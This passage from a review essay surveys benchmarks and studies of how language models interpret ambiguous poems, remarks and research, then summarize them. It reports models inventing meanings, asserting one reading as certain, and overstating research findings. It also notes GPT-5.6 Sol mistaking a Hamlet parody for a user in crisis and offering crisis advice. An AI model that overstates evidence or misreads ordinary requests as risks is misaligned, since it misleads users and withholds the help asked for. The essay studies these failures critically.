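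Some of the summaries contained strange inventions. In T5's summary of Jarrell's poem, the gunner falls into "the state of Alabama" and is shot in the head, neither of which is in the poem. The speaker of Langston Hughes's "Song for a Dark Girl" mourns a lover killed by a lynch mob. In T5's summary, the narrator and a white friend hang him, and Dixie is in South America. In mT5's summary of Thomas Hood's "Gold!", gold "is valued at more than 100m". This sounds like a news report, which fits the researchers' view that training on news made its summaries worse, though mT5 also differs from the other models in other ways.

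Most of the other errors Mahbub and colleagues describe are failures to interpret. For example, T5 took the blood in Carmen Giménez's "Bleeding Heart" literally. The analysis is less convincing on a very short poem in which Rupi Kaur's speaker says she is water, soft enough to offer life and tough enough to drown it. They say the speaker isn't really talking about water, and that the poem conveys how softness and toughness can coexist in her. This is a sensible reading, but they present it as the meaning of the poem and criticize mT5 for describing water instead. By that standard, a cautious summary of a figurative poem counts as an error.

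### KRISTEVA and the most reasonable answer

Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), by contrast, assume in *KRISTEVA* that literary works have no objectively correct interpretations, only more and less reasonable ones. Their benchmark nevertheless uses multiple-choice questions to test close reading, in which a reader interprets a text from the details of its wording and form.

The researchers collected 49 student essays from three exams in an introductory university literature course and excluded those with grades below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the students' points about style and context, which became the correct answers. For most questions, o1-preview wrote three alternatives that were meant to sound plausible but be less convincing. The course instructor checked that each correct answer could be paired with three less reasonable ones. This produced 1,331 questions in 11 tasks, from identifying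 a stylistic feature to explaining how it relates to the work's historical context.

The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, and guessing would get about 25%. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, came first, slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a sample of the questions. The paper reports that the models trailed experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks, but that comparison uses the best of the three readers' scores on each task. The three readers' average beat the best model on only three tasks and tied with it on a fourth. Six of the tasks are shown below.

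| Task | Best model | Best reader | Average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of feature | 49% | 67% | 57% |
| Explain a feature's purpose | 68% | 71% | 61% |
| Rank features by significance | 62% | 75% | 29% |
| Explain a feature's effect on the reader | 76% | 71% | 59% |
| Match features to contexts | 47% | 71% | 53% |
| Explain how a feature and a context connect | 91% | 100% | 78% |

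On the ranking task, one reader scored 75% and the other two scored 0%. Each reader answered few questions of this type, so chance may explain much of the difference. The task also requires judging which image or device matters most, and good readers could easily disagree with a good student about that. Overall agreement between the readers was moderate, at 0.52 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lower between readers from different departments.

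In KRISTEVA, a model picks the most reasonable of four options, so it can answer without claiming that its reading is the only one. But it gets no credit for seeing that two options are defensible, and it never has to write its own interpretation. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong answers written by a model may make the questions easier for models. They based the tasks on a six-step teaching method that begins with paraphrasing the text. KRISTEVA covers the middle three steps and leaves out paraphrase, the step closest to a summary.

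### LALA and answers in the model's own words

LALA, published in October 2026, includes recent models and lets them answer in their own words. Foster and colleagues collected its 236 questions and ideal answers from seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars. Six of these contributors scored all 4,012 answers from the 17 models for accuracy, relevance and how fully they covered the ideal answer. A 0 meant little or no successful analysis, a 1 meant substantial analysis that was incomplete or partly wrong, and a 2 meant a satisfactory answer that covered the required points. The paper reports averages as percentages of the maximum, so a model that got 1 on every question would score 50%.

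Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. These scores and the averages below cover the 222 questions that the researchers could also reword for a second test. The averages include all 17 models, some of them small and weak.

| Category | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 39 | 48.1% |
| Linguistic pragmatics (meaning in context) | 46 | 37.1% |
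| Literary analysis | 40 | 35.1% |
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 37 | 31.3% |
| Misleading premises and altered wording | 20 | 25.4% |
| All questions | 222 | 39.7% |

LALA has no separate category for ambiguity, and its questions about ambiguous wording are spread over several categories, mainly word meaning and meaning in context, which also contain other kinds of question. The finding that even the best models struggle with ambiguity is therefore based on individual questions and the researchers' interpretation of the answers. There is stronger evidence that models handle logic better than literature. Assessors scored each skill that a question required, and the three leading models got full credit for 73% of the skills in logic questions and 53% of the skills in questions about texts.

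In the second test, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the judge and gave the literary analysis answers average scores of 84% for relevance, 37% for accuracy and 28% for coverage of the expert's ideal answer. Omitting any expected point, not just a second reading, would lower the coverage score.

#### "Drop the lore man"

The ideal answer for this item gives both meanings of the reply, an invitation to tell the backstory and a request to leave it out, and says that the exchange doesn't settle which is right. The 17 models averaged 11.8%, or four points out of a possible 34, so at most two gave a fully satisfactory answer and at least 13 scored zero. The assessors seem to have given no credit to most answers that offered only one reading, although the scoring rules allowed a 1 for an incomplete analysis.

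DeepSeek R1 wrote that the listener did not want the backstory "at all" and described the listener as impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview interpreted the reply as an invitation to tell everything, from someone friendly and receptive, and mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but ruled it out. Each model chose a reading and added a matching attitude. These attitudes are opposites, so the four words can't have established both.

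Gemini's choice is easy to defend because "drop" often means "release" in current slang, and many readers would find that meaning more likely here. The question is also about what the speaker is implicitly saying, which suggests a single answer. By LALA's standard, Gemini's mistake was treating a likely reading as certain.

The score for this item was also unstable. It averaged 43.5% when models answered reworded versions of the question and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers. The wording, the answers and the judge had all changed, so any of these could explain the difference. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often models resolve an ambiguity they should have left open.

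#### "Honest" in *Othello*

In another item, the model must show how the word "honest" in *Othello* ends up as "unambiguous praise" of the hero. The premise is false, because characters mostly use the word about Iago, who is deceiving them, and it never becomes clear praise of Othello. A good answer has to reject the task as worded. The models averaged 29.4%, or ten points out of 34, so at least seven of them scored zero.

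As in the question about Othello's jealousy, the user supplies the thesis, so the result is relevant to requests such as "summarize how this poem condemns modern life". It provides little evidence of how a model responds to a request for a plain summary.

The jealousy question had the same average. Its ideal answer quotes Samuel Johnson's explanation that "wretch" was once a term of the fondest tenderness, and describes Othello's endearment as total and unambiguous. But in the same speech Othello says "when I love thee not, Chaos is come again", and many readers hear a warning in that line. The expert's answer rules out this reading, although the speech allows it. A model that corrected the premise and then mentioned the warning would have given a better answer.

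#### Voices, jokes and judges

In one question, models had to explain the effect of rewriting Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of an AI chatbot. All 17 models scored zero because none adequately explained how the new style turned the speech into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. The caution is understandable, but as a reading of the text, the response is an extreme case of attribution drift because it attributes a character's thoughts to the user.

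Another item depends on a pun. A man in a bright shirt gives a woman a gardener's phone number, and when she asks where he got "this number", he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. "Number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. Asked a reworded version, GPT-OSS 120B invented a vinyl record and a track number. Qwen3 14B, a small model that served as a second judge, gave this answer full credit for explaining a double meaning, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it zero. A weak judge can evidently reward an answer for having the form of an interpretation.

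#### Base models and post-trained models

The base models in the study scored close to zero. Ministral 3 14B scored 2.5% as a base model and 34.9% after post-training to follow instructions. DeepSeek V3 rose from 2.7% to 40.5%, and DeepSeek R1, a version trained further in reasoning, reached 49.1%. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds language skills piecemeal and doesn't produce a general ability to interpret.

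The comparison isn't quite equal, because the base models had a shorter answer limit and a different prompt format, and the Ministral base model returned 22 blank answers. It also can't show whether post-training makes models more or less likely to settle on one reading, since a base model that never explains "Drop the lore man" hasn't preserved the ambiguity. Other studies address that effect more directly.

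### From answering questions to writing summaries

All of these benchmarks except PoemSum ask questions that direct the model to what needs interpreting. Asking what "Drop the lore man" implies already marks the reply as worth explaining. If the line appeared in a story of several pages, a model summarizing the story would have to pick it out without that help. Even if the model could identify both meanings, it might include only one because a summary has to be short.

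*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) separately tests whether a model can detect that a Chinese sentence is ambiguous, how it explains an ambiguous sentence, and how it interprets the sentence once told that it is ambiguous. A request for a summary resembles the second test, because the model isn't told about the ambiguity. A model that did well only on the third could give the different readings when told that a sentence was ambiguous, but would rarely mention them otherwise.

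Famous texts also cause problems because models may have memorized them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had probably memorized 41% of a selected sample of poems from two major poetry websites. Recalling published criticism can affect a test in either direction. Critics have written a great deal about "honest" in *Othello*, so a model could reject the false premise by recalling what they wrote. If critics mostly agree about a poem, recalling their work would favor one reading.

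*'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) tries to distinguish a model's own analysis from its recall of published criticism. The study gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview thirteen short passages and asked each model to identify any allusions. Some came from Cormac McCarthy's novels and contained biblical echoes that scholars had already documented. Others were imitations of McCarthy that a different model had written minutes earlier, each with a planted biblical echo. No critic could have discussed the new passages, so a model that found those echoes must have recognized them itself. Unpublished poems, like those that Wang and colleagues used, serve the same purpose. The prompt also told the models to answer "uncertain" or "no allusion" instead of inventing an allusion, an option that most of the benchmarks lack. Thirteen passages are too few to estimate a rate, but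 the method would work for larger sets.

The ideal answers are the hardest problem. Foster and colleagues say that about 50 of them are only examples of one possible correct answer, and that assessors had to judge responses in those cases against the question. They defend LALA's objectivity by pointing out that the human assessors and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the 17 models almost identically. But both used the same ideal answers, so we can't tell from their agreement whether an ideal answer was too narrow. Only one person scored each response, so the study also didn't measure how often experts would disagree. For future versions, the researchers recommend that the ideal answer to any question about ambiguity list the competing readings that a complete response must identify.

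### A proposal for interpretive assignments

Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose a way to score interpretations without a single ideal answer. Their September 2026 paper contains no experiments. It starts from an observation about literary scholars, who can disagree with a reading and still recognize that it has good support. They want evaluators to make three separate judgments:

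1. Does the response contain identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a statement attributed to the wrong person?
2. How well does it connect accurate evidence to its reading, and how does it treat the alternatives?
3. How plausible does each expert find the reading?

Hershcovich and colleagues' main example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", whose narrator compares elderly Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen after a hard winter journey to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect the heavenly city with her failing health and approaching death. Another might enjoy the comedy of a practical old woman inspecting heaven. Both readings can be true at once, so the researchers would have experts grade each one separately. Where readings exclude each other, as with the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw*, each expert would divide 100% between them. The evaluators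 would keep every expert's figures to distinguish one expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts.

Under this scheme, "Blake argues that sexual shame corrupts love" would fail the first judgment because it attributes to Blake a claim that his speaker doesn't make. "The poem links love with harm" would pass. But even a correct single-bullet summary would do badly on the second judgment, because it has no room for evidence. Anyone who used the scheme for summaries would need to adapt it, perhaps by asking the model afterwards which lines support each interpretive claim. Hershcovich and colleagues briefly discuss summaries, saying that several can be valid, that errors of fact and context can still be assessed, and that experts should also consider which events and characters a summary emphasizes.

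They recommend using less familiar works and comparing a model's interpretation of a passage before and after it reads the whole text. This would catch a reading that a later scene rules out, like the romantic one in the story about the valentine. They also want experts to challenge the model's reading and observe its response. A good model would revise its reading if the expert produced new evidence, but keep a well-supported reading if the expert merely disagreed.

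The scheme would be expensive because it needs several specialists for every text. It also depends on the specialists distinguishing readings they disagree with from readings that are badly argued, and Hershcovich and colleagues accept that their ability to do this reliably still needs testing. They also warn that a model could learn to sound as cautious as a scholar while still making unsupported claims. A summary could invent a theme for "The Sick Rose" and then add that the poem resists any single interpretation, which is true of almost any poem.

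## Responses to ambiguous situations and to empty statements

Readers can dispute whether a text supports the single meaning a summary gives it. Some researchers avoid this problem by using inputs that support no single reading, such as a description of a friend's puzzling behavior or a sentence that sounds deep but means nothing. If a model gives such an input a definite meaning, that meaning must come from the model. However, none of these inputs is an author's finished work, so the experiments can reveal habits that a model might bring to a poem, but not how much the poem's wording would limit those habits.

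### Ambiguous personal situations

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. Each situation had to allow several explanations that would lead to different actions, with no way to check what the other person intended. In one, a woman laughs at everything the narrator says all evening, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. In March 2025 the researchers put each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, which produced 72 responses. The first author then coded the responses for three patterns, which could overlap:

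- *Narrative closure* gives a single account of what happened or what the other person meant. It appeared in 29 responses (40%).
- *Normative advice under uncertainty* recommends an action that presupposes one reading. It appeared in 63 responses (87.5%).
- *False epistemic signaling* uses words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still builds the response around one favored conclusion. It also appeared in 63.

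Yuan and colleagues report that only 9 of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty open.

False epistemic signaling is the hardest of these to spot. When a student asked whether a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it" and then explained "what might really be going on". Claude hedged but gave the student only one explanation. A summary could do the same by saying that "The Sick Rose" "perhaps suggests" that shame corrupts love, without offering any other reading. A check for missing words like "may" would not catch this.

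The published counts are inconsistent. Gemini gave advice that presupposed a reading in all 24 of its responses and GPT-4o did so in 23, while Claude showed false epistemic signaling in 22. At least 69 responses therefore had one of these patterns, so at most three kept the situation open, but the headline figure is nine. That figure may instead count the responses without such advice, eight from Claude and one from GPT-4o.

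Counting advice as closure is also strict. One user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Gemini leaned toward one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" to "remove the ambiguity". The researchers count this as closure because the advice treats the situation as awkwardness the friends can repair. But someone who had no idea what the friend was thinking might well give the same advice. Since summaries seldom give advice, the 40% for narrative closure is a better guide to how often a model might state one reading of a text. Even that figure includes a response in which Gemini described the woman's interest as only "a strong possibility".

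The study had only one coder, so it could not measure agreement between coders, and nobody asked people the same questions. Yuan and colleagues say they wanted to identify a pattern, not estimate how common it is. The questions also invited an answer, as in "What does that tell you?" Every prompt came with instructions to help someone "interpret an ambiguous interpersonal situation". Unlike a plain request for a summary, these instructions encourage an interpretation, but they also tell the model that the situation is ambiguous.

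The models responded somewhat differently depending on whether the narrator was personally involved. When the narrator was involved, the models developed the narrator's own view in 13 of 36 responses and replaced it with a different, equally definite account in 3. When the narrator described someone else's situation, the figures were 7 and 6. Flattery alone doesn't explain these responses, because the models also settled on one account when they disagreed with the narrator. A request for a summary often contains no view to agree with, though some do, such as "summarize this poem about grief," which assumes the poem is about grief.

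### Sentences that only sound deep

Some sentences seem profound but have no clear meaning, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, found that people with a more intuitive style of thinking were more likely to judge such sentences profound. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, had GPT-4 and several smaller models rate the same sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and compared the ratings with those of the 198 people in the original study.

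The models rated the empty sentences 3.70 on average, and people rated them 2.56. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below 3 as a judgment that a sentence isn't profound, but a 2 on the scale means "somewhat profound", so people also found some profundity in these sentences on average.

GPT-4 rated mundane and motivational sentences higher than people did, by about as much as it overrated the empty ones, so it may simply give high ratings in general. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the empty sentences, while Tk-Instruct underrated all three kinds. Giving GPT-4 one or three examples brought its ratings of the empty sentences close to people's, but prompting it to reason step by step did not. Llama 2 gave higher ratings after training on human preferences than before, which hints that such training raises ratings, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

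A later student project points to vocabulary as a cause. Thomas (2026) built a set of 600 statements, including 200 genuinely profound quotations, to examine how language models represent profundity internally. The representations followed abstract vocabulary more than real depth.

Asking a model to explain a made-up idiom tests interpretation more directly than asking it to rate a statement, because the model has to say what the idiom means. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the example "You can't lick a badger twice", which Google's automated search answers explained as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. Zwicky (2025), in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes a WIRED article reporting that the feature would also confirm that an invented phrase was a real saying and explain its origin. The guess about the badger is sensible,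 and a person might make the same one, but the claim that people already use the saying is unsupported.

Real idioms can also be ambiguous, since many have a literal meaning too. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found systematic biases in how models interpreted such phrases without context. Models with a stronger bias toward figurative meanings were generally better at identifying figurative uses. This bias can help with a poem full of metaphors, but it would hurt with a word that the poet meant literally, such as Donne's "spirits".

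### Models that reject nonsense

Newer models vary widely in how they handle meaningless questions. The model-comparison site Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, partly recognizes the problem or accepts the nonsense. Across 88 configurations, the rate of clear rejection ran from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company usually accepted such questions until late 2025.

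Longer reasoning did not reliably help on BullshitBench, and it made several model families worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason often made them worse at declining questions that have no answer. Arena suggests that such training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives. If so, a reasoning model might work harder to find a thesis in a poem that has none, though neither benchmark tests this.

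The 91% should be treated with caution. Every question in the set is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. A critique of the benchmark, *BullshitBench v2*, describes a case in which Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a warning that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, followed by a definition and a scoring framework built on it. All three judges scored this as a failure. The critique's objection is that the model had noticed the problem and was trying to help. But readers could easily forget the warning and keep the framework, just as they might forget the "perhaps" attached to a summary's only interpretation.

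Rejecting an incoherent question is useful in law or medicine, but the same habit would be a fault in a reader of surreal poetry, where the most important line may make no literal sense.

### Nonsense with a point

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested whether models can find the point of remarks that only look like nonsense, which they call Drivelology, or "nonsense with depth". One example, "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit ...", mocks people who display their politics by shopping. In another, the speaker encourages the listener not to give up on a dream, then adds "Keep sleeping!"

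The researchers collected more than 1,200 examples in English, Mandarin, Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean, mostly from social media. Human experts wrote an explanation of each, and GPT-4.5 helped write four wrong ones. The models had to distinguish Drivelology from proverbs, ordinary quotations and pure nonsense, explain what each remark implied, and choose the right explanation from a list. DeepSeek V3 did best on most tests.

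| Task | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize Drivelology | 58% | 82% |
| Explain the implied meaning (a model judge's score out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Choose the explanation from five | 77% | 87% |
| Choose again, with "none of the above" added | 2% | 27% |

The last row is the most relevant to imposed arguments. Random guessing among six options would score about 17%, and most of the models scored lower. Either they kept choosing an explanation when none was right, or they rejected the right one when it was there. The first is more likely, since the same models usually chose the right explanation when they had only five options. Larger models did much better. In a further test with English prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 6% and the largest 46%.

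The models picked the right explanation about four times in five, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that models consistently fail to grasp layered meaning. They also tested only models that were small or are now old. The researchers say that the remarks invite several plausible readings and that their own annotators sometimes classified the same remark differently. The joke about Guevara, for example, could count as a paradox or as a play on what Guevara stands for. But each remark had only one approved explanation, so a model could lose credit for a different good reading.

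### Why both faults can occur

The profoundness study suggests that models find too much meaning in empty sentences, and the Drivelology study suggests that they find too little in silly ones. Models could make both mistakes if they rely on how a sentence sounds, since a sentence about consciousness and coherence resembles serious philosophy and a joke about merchandise resembles other jokes. Thomas's finding about abstract vocabulary fits this explanation. But the two studies tested different models, so they don't show that any one model makes both mistakes.

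How well a model handles a strange sentence also depends on the task. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how much sense 200 strange sentences from earlier research made. The models gave lower scores than people did. But when the same models wrote a context in which each sentence would make sense, people's average rating of the sentences rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Two people gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating on its own. Its rating rose to 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

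A model can rate a sentence as nonsense and still invent a meaning for it when asked for one. The procedure may explain part of the gap between models and people. People alternated between rating sentences with and without a context, which may have prompted them to imagine contexts of their own. The human ratings also agreed only weakly with each other.

Asking a model to summarize a text is closer to asking what the text means than to asking for a rating. The model might therefore summarize an essay full of grand abstractions as having a firmer thesis than it does, or leave out the serious point of a comic story. Testing this would require asking one model to summarize both kinds of text.

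### Questions with several correct answers

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has at least two correct answers, because it doesn't say which film it means. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, point out that a model which has only learned about one of the films can't offer the other answer. They separate the ambiguity of the question from the part of it that a given model can use. If *W*(*x*) is the set of correct answers to question *x*, the model's share of that set is

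> *M*(*x*) = { *y* in *W*(*x*) : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0 }

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*. In practice they ignore negligible probabilities. Larger models had more of the correct answers available, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

Larger models don't necessarily show users more of the answers. Tang and colleagues tested which answers a model had available by giving it a clarified question for each one, such as a question naming the 1967 film, and checking whether it answered reliably. They also asked models to list every plausible answer to the original question. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the answers it had available 35% of the time, and a small Qwen model did so 15% of the time. They also cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked whether it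 is ambiguous, but otherwise just answer it.

A summary can therefore leave out a second reading either because the model never learned the allusion that reading depends on, or because the model can produce both readings but gives only one. Asking the model for other readings would help only in the second case.

Tang and colleagues' own method for finding a model's answers would be hard to use on a poem. It works in three steps:

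1. The model lists possible answers several times.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer is correct.
3. It answers the rewritten question repeatedly, and the answer stays on the list if it comes back often enough.

The last step removes many wrong answers to factual questions, though not errors that a model repeats consistently. It would remove very few unsupported readings of a poem, because a model that has to read Blake's rose as innocence will produce that reading whether or not the poem supports it. The step would have to check the reading against the poem's lines instead.

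### Clues for ambiguous pictures

Models don't always add meaning to ambiguous material. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, used the party game Dixit. One player writes a clue for a dreamlike picture, and the others add their own pictures and try to identify the original. The writer scores only if some players find it and others don't, so a good clue has to be ambiguous. For a picture of a woman in the snow, one player wrote "Let it go", after the song from *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the picture. The model GLM-4.6V-Flash wrote a literal description, "A woman in a long blue cloak".

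Six open-weight models each wrote clues for 350 rounds that people had played online, using the same card as the human player in each round. Two Gemini models then rated the clues. In an earlier check, their ratings had matched those of a five-person panel about as well as individual panel members' ratings did. The Gemini models judged 2% of the human clues too specific. For models prompted with only the rules, the figure was 28% for Gemma 3, the best model, and 93% for GLM.

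All six models improved with a second prompt, which included instructions to think about the other players and to prefer figurative or abstract language. Gemma's clues were rated almost as ambiguous as people's. But the judges still found the right card for 87% of Gemma's clues and only 34% of people's, so Gemma's clues were much less ambiguous in play.

Changing the prompt hardly affected how often the models used cultural references. About 43% of people's clues depended on some cultural knowledge, compared with 4% of the models'. The comparison favors people somewhat, because they chose which picture to play and often had a clue in mind, while the models had to write about whatever picture they received. The models were also fairly small, and Kommers and colleagues expect that larger ones could do the task in its current form.

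Kommers and colleagues call the overly specific clues ambiguity collapse, but this is a different problem from a summary that imposes a thesis. "A woman in a long blue cloak" is a poor clue because it describes the picture too plainly. Like the cautious description of "The Sick Rose", it adds no argument. The second prompt led Gemma to write "Lost in quiet contemplation" for the same picture, which is a better clue but gives the woman a state of mind. A user who asks for a more evocative summary of a poem might get a similar addition.

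## Summaries of essays, research and news that strengthen or reattribute claims

Researchers and journalists usually state how certain a claim is, which cases it covers and who holds each opinion. A checker can compare each sentence of a summary with its source and see whether a "may", a number or a name has disappeared. This is harder with a poem, so studies of research and news summaries show more clearly how models strengthen or reattribute claims.

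### How one result becomes a general rule

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries with their sources. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and 100 full-length reports of clinical studies. Ten models, all now old, wrote the summaries. Four were from the period of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and the researchers tested the other six, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

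The researchers looked for three markers of a broadened claim. Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "In this trial, 60% of the patients who took the drug slept better."

- *Present tense*: "60% of patients who take the drug sleep better." The claim now extends beyond the people in the trial.
- *Generic statement*: "Patients who take the drug sleep better." Without a number, this could mean some patients, most or all.
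- *Recommendation*: "Patients with insomnia should take the drug." The report described a result and gave no advice.

LLaMA 3.3 70B made the first two changes at once when it summarized a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots. According to the source, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. The model wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin". It hedged with "suggests" but dropped the 90-day limit and the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee counted claims like this as broadened, and noted that many of the others had hedges too.

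The researchers counted a summary as an overgeneralization if it had at least one marker and its source had none. They checked only whether the source had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it. This is also the right test for an imposed argument. The table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that overgeneralized under each of three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
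|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of the medical abstracts already contained a marker, so their summaries could not count as broadened. LLaMA broadened 71 of the other 80. In the multidisciplinary journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a marker, because the scientists themselves had written in general terms. The high rates in the table come from medical abstracts, where scientists are unusually careful about generalizing.

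The headline rate depends heavily on verb tense. In the published breakdown for the four older models, under every prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This makes sense, since generic statements are in the present tense by definition. But a change of tense can be minor. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. ChatGPT-4o made a more serious change when it summarized a study that associated healthy habits with a lower risk of diabetes. It wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a correlation into a cause, a change that none of the three markers covers.

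Experts broadened claims less often than models did. They had already summarized the 100 clinical reports for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the reports. The odds that a model's summary contained a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek, based on the paper's regression coefficients. The comparison left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and a university press officer might have exaggerated more.

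Models may broaden claims partly because they rate broad claims as convincing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked it.

### Asking for accuracy and supplying the full text

The third prompt in the table included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies", and it roughly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek got much worse, LLaMA 3.3 barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the prompt produced longer summaries. A single broad sentence was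 enough for a summary to count as broadened, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

*Temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a clearer effect. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested much newer systems in a different way. Seven systems searched the web and wrote research reports with citations. The researchers call a conclusion *smoothed* if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. To measure this, they used models at each step:

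1. One model extracted the report's main conclusions.
2. A second collected evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents, and a third looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it.
3. The method grouped the evidence by topic, and a model judge scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

On the largest set of questions, the judge gave 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions a score of 3 or more for how badly they were smoothed, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarizing science because its summaries stayed closest to the source. The newer results come from a different task, combining dozens of documents, so they don't contradict that finding, but they show that it is risky to choose a model by its maker's earlier record. The percentages are approximate, because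 a person who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed that the smoothing was at least that bad in 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or more.

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the full text of those documents in the prompt and web search turned off, which is closer to what happens when a user pastes in an article. They also tried instructing the systems to match each claim to the strength of the evidence.

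| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Even with the full text, Sonnet 5 smoothed about half of its conclusions. The instructions helped most when the model also had the evidence needed to follow them. One report on how AI systems retain old skills concluded that protection "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of its sources described successful systems that froze what they had learned. The revision kept the main point and listed both methods. A summary of an ambiguous text needs a similar correction, though in this case the sources named the alternatives.

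Sometimes the part of the source that a model reads is already overconfident. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the abstract and the conclusion stated it more strongly than the discussion section did. A model that sees only the abstract could match the abstract's confidence and still mislead someone about the paper. This can't explain the broadened summaries in the 2025 study, because the researchers compared each summary with the same text that the model had received.

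### Opinions that become facts

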